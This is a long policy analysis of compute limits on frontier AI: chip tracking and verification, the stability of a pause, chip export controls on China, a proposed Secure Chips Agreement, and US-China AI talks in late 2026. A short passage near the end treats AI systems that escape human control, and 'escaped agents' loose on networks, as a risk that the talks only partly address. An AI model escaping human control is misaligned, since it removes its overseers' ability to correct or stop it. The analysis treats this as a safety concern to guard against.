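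Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to look for chips through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Even so, a country could break the agreement openly and use its monitored chips to build a dangerous system quickly. If the parties had instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI.

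### Better methods wear a ceiling down

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in 4.2 years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today (3<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 100). The limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster would have to fall below a single chip within three years to stay equally strict. A single invention can bring a larger drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

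Developers also increasingly improve a model's answers by using more compute after training, so a ceiling on training alone may not hold.

For these reasons the draft agreement also bans some AI research. Its supporters do not claim that chip control is sufficient, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) states that it isn't. The paper cites a study of two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half the innovations behind them had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody knows a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Other ideas work only at large scale, and testing those takes enough chips for inspectors to notice.

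Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that researchers obey a ban. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, target secret projects. Others, such as resident auditors and automated code reviews, apply to known companies. Inspectors could also examine training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might invent such a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method, and inspectors would stop it there.

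Scher guesses informally that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress in methods fell in proportion, a 90 per cent cut would stretch the 4.2 years to 42. But the guess is speculative, and it depends on the research being done by people, perhaps tens of thousands of them, who might fear prison or report a colleague. AI systems may soon do most of this research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, which is why Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

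This objection is serious for a permanent ceiling but much weaker for a temporary one. A rule meant to gain a year or two can still work despite a threefold improvement in methods, especially if regulators lower the limit as methods improve.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

If a rule on chip use stops companies from developing stronger models but lets factories keep making chips, a country that breaks the rule later can use more chips and move faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out how this affects a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind.

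At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. This is longer than six months because it would have less and less to copy from a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, with far more compute, it would need only 5.7 months. The visible gap in capability would be the same, but the leader would have less than half as much time to discover the secret work and respond.

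Gan then asks when both countries would still agree to the pause. In the example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the rival discovers the advance in time, the open race resumes and the cheating country gets 1.0. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so a country gains nothing by cheating once *p* is at least 32 per cent.

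The less time catching up takes, the more monitoring is needed to reach 32 per cent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 is enough only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, after which the agreement no longer works.

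| Change to the example | Month until which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

The pause in the example is planned to last 36 months. After month 31.8, cheating couldn't succeed before the end, so cheaper monitoring protects almost the whole pause. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and the countries in the model can't renegotiate, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

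The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay. Its plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July, would postpone superintelligence until 2040 and includes a five-year pause from 2035. The project itself warns that unused compute could cause a very fast burst of progress if an international agreement broke down.

In Gan's model, the time needed to catch up shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so control of chip supply could remove this problem. If the parties stopped adding chips during the pause, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more, above the 6.9 months that the agreement needs. A cap on chip production is a slow way to restrain a laboratory, but it would be a good way to keep a pause stable.

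### A government that profits from the leaders

The United States has the most influence over the chip supply and is also home to the leading developers. It gains tax revenue, investment and military advantages from their growth, so it would lose more by limiting them than by denying chips to a Chinese company. In an August 2026 report, IFP, the think tank whose projections of computing power Alexander used, urged Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. It also recommended working with China on ways to verify future limits. A government can pursue both aims, but every new data centre is one more that a later limit would have to cover.

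The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control other chokepoints and could in theory withhold chipmaking machines, chips or memory from American companies. But they would lose some of their best customers and risk retaliation from a country they rely on for security. A limit on the leading developers will therefore probably need American consent.

The developers don't entirely oppose public control. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a particular limit.

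The strength of a government's economic motive also depends on the policy it chooses. A cap on chip sales would directly cost Nvidia and the data-centre companies money. Quotas would let them keep selling and would force laboratories to serve more customers, which could raise revenue at a company that has been turning customers away. The cost would come later, when the laboratories had weaker new models to sell. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation, although some measures might need Congress. If so, the main obstacle is the government's willingness to act.

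### The power to ration compute

Whoever runs a strict system of compute control would have great power over everyone who depends on AI. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. A government could use the controls to entrench itself permanently, especially where democracy is already weakening. The writer, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, accepts that some of them are justified but argues that the risk grows as controls get stricter.

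The essay rejects the comparison between chips and uranium. A government can control uranium without watching the people who use electricity from a nuclear power station. But AI chips do many kinds of legitimate work, and inspectors looking for dangerous uses may have to examine the legitimate ones too. The writer spent months searching for a technical method that would expose dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. This is a problem for proposals that rely on chips to enforce detailed rules. It matters less for a check that shows only whether a chip is busy, though such a check provides little information.

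Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their agreement would prevent this, and they suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. The reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who think it is distant or impossible, the agreement would create new surveillance powers to prevent something they don't expect to happen soon, if ever.

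Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a training run. This shared control makes it harder for one government to exploit the system against the other, but either could still use its list of researchers and chip owners against critics at home. Scher acknowledges that governments could use many of the 28 methods for political repression, while whistleblower schemes carry little such risk.

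Limits on leading developers are easier to abuse when officials have more discretion. The AI Futures Project points out that a quota applies to all frontier companies equally, and that it is relatively easy to catch a company that has bribed officials to overlook a breach. Risk assessments, by contrast, depend on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked and nobody could prove bias. A cluster licence has the same weakness if officials can refuse it without clear criteria.

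Quotas for the leading developers would also involve supervising far fewer people than a worldwide ban. The quotas would require auditors in perhaps five to ten companies, while a ban would require governments to find every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips and keep track of thousands of researchers. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a much stronger argument against the ban than against the quotas.

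## Do controls aimed at rivals make a limit on everyone easier or harder?

The United States is unlikely to hold back its own leading developers for long while Chinese ones are free to catch up, so a lasting limit probably needs China's agreement. The United States could offer to ease its present chip controls in exchange, but those controls also give China a reason to do without American chips and to doubt American intentions.

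### How many governments have to agree?

A limit is easier to negotiate among few parties than among many. Suppose each government whose country has a leading developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a limit. The chance that all of them accept is 64 per cent with two governments, but only 33 per cent with five. Chip controls would therefore make a limit much more likely if they kept a third, fourth and fifth country from having a leading developer.

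Cost, more than chip controls, already limits how many countries would have to agree to a limit. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would require tens of millions of H100-class chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any company outside the United States and China could pay for this. The controls haven't removed China from the group, and it is the one country besides the United States whose agreement clearly matters.

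Controls on chipmaking tools help less directly, by limiting who can sell AI chips. In 2025 AI Frontiers found only one announced plan to install Huawei's AI chips outside China. The plan was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Countries that want many advanced chips therefore buy from companies that obey American export law, and Washington could allow sales only to countries that accept a safety rule. If Huawei could supply comparable chips, those countries could refuse the rule and buy from China.

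### Chips as an offer

A government that withholds chips can promise to supply them later if the buyer accepts limits on how it uses them. Chinese developers have wanted these chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money, according to AI Frontiers.

The H200 has been a disappointing test of this leverage. The US began licensing sales in January 2026, but the Chinese government advised the country's laboratories not to buy. Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed products to China by 17 November, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Three days later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

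But the H200 is Nvidia's second-tier chip. Beijing's advice shows that it won't sacrifice Chinese chipmakers' sales to get the H200, not that it would refuse Nvidia's best chips. Its protests against the November rule on rented computing suggest that it still values access to those best chips.

Giving China chips in exchange for accepting limits would add to the compute that inspectors have to watch. The trade makes most sense if the limits apply to training, because China could then use the imported chips to serve customers with existing models.

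China would also have to believe that the chips will keep coming. Chatham House calls recent American policy inconsistent because President Trump has loosened controls while Congress has pushed to tighten them. It worries mainly about allies who have to plan around these changes. The problem is worse for a rival, which would accept limits now in return for deliveries that a later president or Congress could stop.

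Washington has so far not made such an offer. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that the United States had taken all export controls with a national security purpose "off the table" in trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would make such an offer permanent. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A new International AI Agency would certify how each country regulates its frontier developers, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI,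 so that members gain more than permission to buy chips.

The agreement would begin with the chip registry, audits and on-chip features described earlier. It would help enforce the agency's safety rules only in the last phase.

Belfield's proposed agreement builds on the existing export controls, so even someone who dislikes their present purpose has a reason to keep them. The agreement would keep the power to deny chips but change the test for receiving them. Today a company fails the test if it has its headquarters in China. Under the agreement, China could pass by regulating its developers and admitting inspectors. In principle the United States would face the same test, though Taiwan, which makes most of its AI chips, is unlikely to apply it.

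The plan's main weakness is timing. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades, as the nuclear ones did, and the offer loses its value once China can make comparable chips. He also concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better methods greatly reduced the compute needed or developers could spread training across many small sites.

### Using the tracking system for another purpose

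A common limit requires records of where large clusters are and who uses them. The November rule already requires some of these records, such as the monthly reports on chips for exempt American companies. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers also have to look beyond a data centre's direct customer, because the customer may be training a model for somebody else. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Chatham House discusses, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

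A regulator could use the same registers and compliance staff to enforce a limit on everyone, but the registers have large gaps. Export records don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the leading developers have many of their biggest clusters, and they list customers but not what those customers train. The records also go only to the American government. China would be unlikely to trust a register that its rival compiled to keep chips from Chinese companies, so the two countries would need a shared one. The November rule gives companies useful practice in tracking chips, but it provides little of the information needed to verify compliance with a treaty.

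### Is China escaping the chokepoint?

The controls may also destroy the leverage they create. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, and its orders help pay for better Chinese chips. Once China can supply itself, it won't need an American offer to sell it chips.

The market figures support this view less than they seem to. The Korea Times cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, with Chinese suppliers taking almost all the rest. But Chinese suppliers can gain market share without producing more. If they sold 66 units in both years and foreign sales fell from 34 units to 17.5, the foreign share would still drop to 21 per cent. The forecast therefore suggests that China will buy a smaller share of its chips from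 abroad, but it doesn't show how close China is to having enough of its own.

Other evidence suggests that it is far from that point. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he speaks for a government that wants its controls to look effective. Huawei's output is also projected to fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that China has made real progress since 2022 and has become more confident of supplying itself. Both can be true, because an industry can grow quickly and still fall further behind a faster-growing competitor. China's confidence may matter as much for bargaining as its output, since a government that expects to be self-sufficient soon has little reason to accept limits in return for chips.

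Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to find more efficient ways to train models. Chatham House also attributes DeepSeek's success to better methods. If they are right, export controls weaken any future compute limit on everyone, even if China never makes a good chip, because developers could train more capable systems with the same amount of compute.

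DeepSeek's record is weak evidence that chip shortages push developers to find more efficient methods, since nobody knows what its engineers would have discovered with more chips. American laboratories also keep improving their methods, even though they have plenty of chips. More chips might even have sped up DeepSeek's progress by allowing more experiments.

### Withholding tools and withholding chips

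Controls on chipmaking tools help preserve the chokepoint by making it harder for China to replace American chips, but controls on finished chips weaken it by giving China more to gain from replacing them.

AI Frontiers credits the tool controls with a large effect. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block the sale of EUV machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably many more later. AI Frontiers thinks SMIC could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The US commerce secretary estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with the roughly one million Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024. Chinese companies still wanted American chips because domestic ones were not available in large numbers.

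AI Frontiers finds that the controls on chips themselves had much less effect than the controls on chipmaking tools, and did not keep Chinese laboratories from producing competitive models. The size of the tool controls' effect is uncertain because estimating it depends on what would have happened without them, but machines that only one company in the world can build are plainly hard to replace.

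A simple calculation shows how denying China tools and denying it chips interact. Assume that the time China needs to become self-sufficient equals the work required divided by the product of its yearly effort and what each unit of effort achieves. Suppose that this takes ten years without controls, that denying tools halves what each unit of effort achieves, and that denying chips raises the effort by half.

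| | China can buy chips | China cannot buy chips |
|---|---|---|
| China can buy tools | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| China cannot buy tools | 20 years | 13.3 years |

With these invented numbers, the chokepoint lasts longest if the United States sells chips but not tools. The present policy, which restricts both, still makes it last longer than having no controls. But selling chips gives Chinese developers more compute now and shortens the American lead. So someone who wants to delay Chinese AI in 2027 and someone who wants leverage for a treaty in 2035 could disagree about selling chips but agree about restricting tools.

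Beijing's response to the H200 weakens the case for selling chips to China. If China discourages purchases to protect its own manufacturers, it puts extra effort into developing domestic chips even when American ones are available, and sales no longer prolong the chokepoint. Chinese policy might have been different if the United States had never restricted chips, but lifting the restrictions now wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

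### Distrust

An agreement to limit compute requires each country to believe the other will probably keep it. In Gan's example of a pause, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from an open race. Suppose it gets nothing if its rival cheats successfully. Signing is then worth 2.5 times the chance that the rival complies, so a country should sign only if it thinks that chance is above 40 per cent. If being cheated is a disaster worth −1, the chance must exceed 57 per cent.

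The controls give China reasons to think that agreements with the United States are less likely to last. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the controls "economic coercion". Neither government has published a promise by Trump not to tighten the controls, so outsiders can't tell whether he broke one. But a new restriction three days before a summit makes it harder to persuade China that agreements will last.

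China's actions have been milder than its words. In 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. Eight days after the new chip rule appeared, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). According to the article, Chinese export controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war.

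The minerals dispute is the best recent evidence that a country can trade access to a critical supply for concessions. China, which produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, gained from its power to withhold such materials because it was willing to relax its restrictions. The United States has the same kind of power over chips but treats its controls as a security matter and won't negotiate over them.

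### A race to be won

Controls that aim to preserve a lead also encourage people to think of AI as a race, in which a limit on everyone looks like a favour to whoever is behind. Trump reasoned this way in September when, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading "by at least a year", and that a leader doesn't open up its work to others.

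A president who sees a proposed limit as a rival's attempt to catch up may like it less the further ahead his country is, which is a problem for the theory that a larger lead makes the leader more willing to bargain. The chip controls aren't the only source of that view, though. American companies were already citing the Chinese threat to argue against regulation in 2018, before the present controls existed.

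The controls may have strengthened this way of thinking in China as well. AI Frontiers suggests that China's leaders learned from the controls how important data centres were, which led state-owned companies to buy AI chips that they couldn't use well. Media reports put the unused share of China's AI chips as high as 80 per cent. But AI Frontiers says the evidence that the controls led to these purchases is weak, and poor management would also explain the idle chips.

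Trump was more open to rules after he met Xi in November. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On the same trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He might accept a light joint standard for testing, but a ceiling on training would reduce the value he wants to protect.

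### The talks of September to December 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials still had to contact one another directly. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the next meeting was planned to cover how officials would warn each other of safety problems, test advanced systems and manage misuse. In the same week the United States and nine partners, including South Korea and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain from theft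 and smuggling. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The new chip rule followed on 16 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that none of the written statements from the meeting include this understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

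Xi's phrase covers misalignment, at least in general terms. The understanding Bessent described is mainly about war. A country could honor it fully while one of its civilian laboratories trained a system that escapes human control. The incident channel and shared testing methods could help more with misalignment, since an early warning about escaped agents might let the other country protect its networks. But they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

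In their public statements about these talks, neither government has mentioned a limit on compute or the size of training runs. They may have discussed one privately, but the known agenda covers only warnings, testing, misuse and military use.

Tensions rose again after Shenzhen. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Sky News Arabia reports that three American government bodies then warned companies about new Chinese regulations under which China could seize the assets of firms that comply with US export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. If China enforces the regulations this way, a chip supplier with property in China would risk losing it by obeying American law.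 A common rule that both governments supported would remove that conflict.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trade may take up most of their time, because the truce ends on 10 January. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new chip rule before it decides whether to retaliate. The two presidents could bargain over the rule's licensing criteria, which have not been published. Washington could offer more licences for rented compute in return for inspections of large training runs in China, and accept the same inspections at home. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange.
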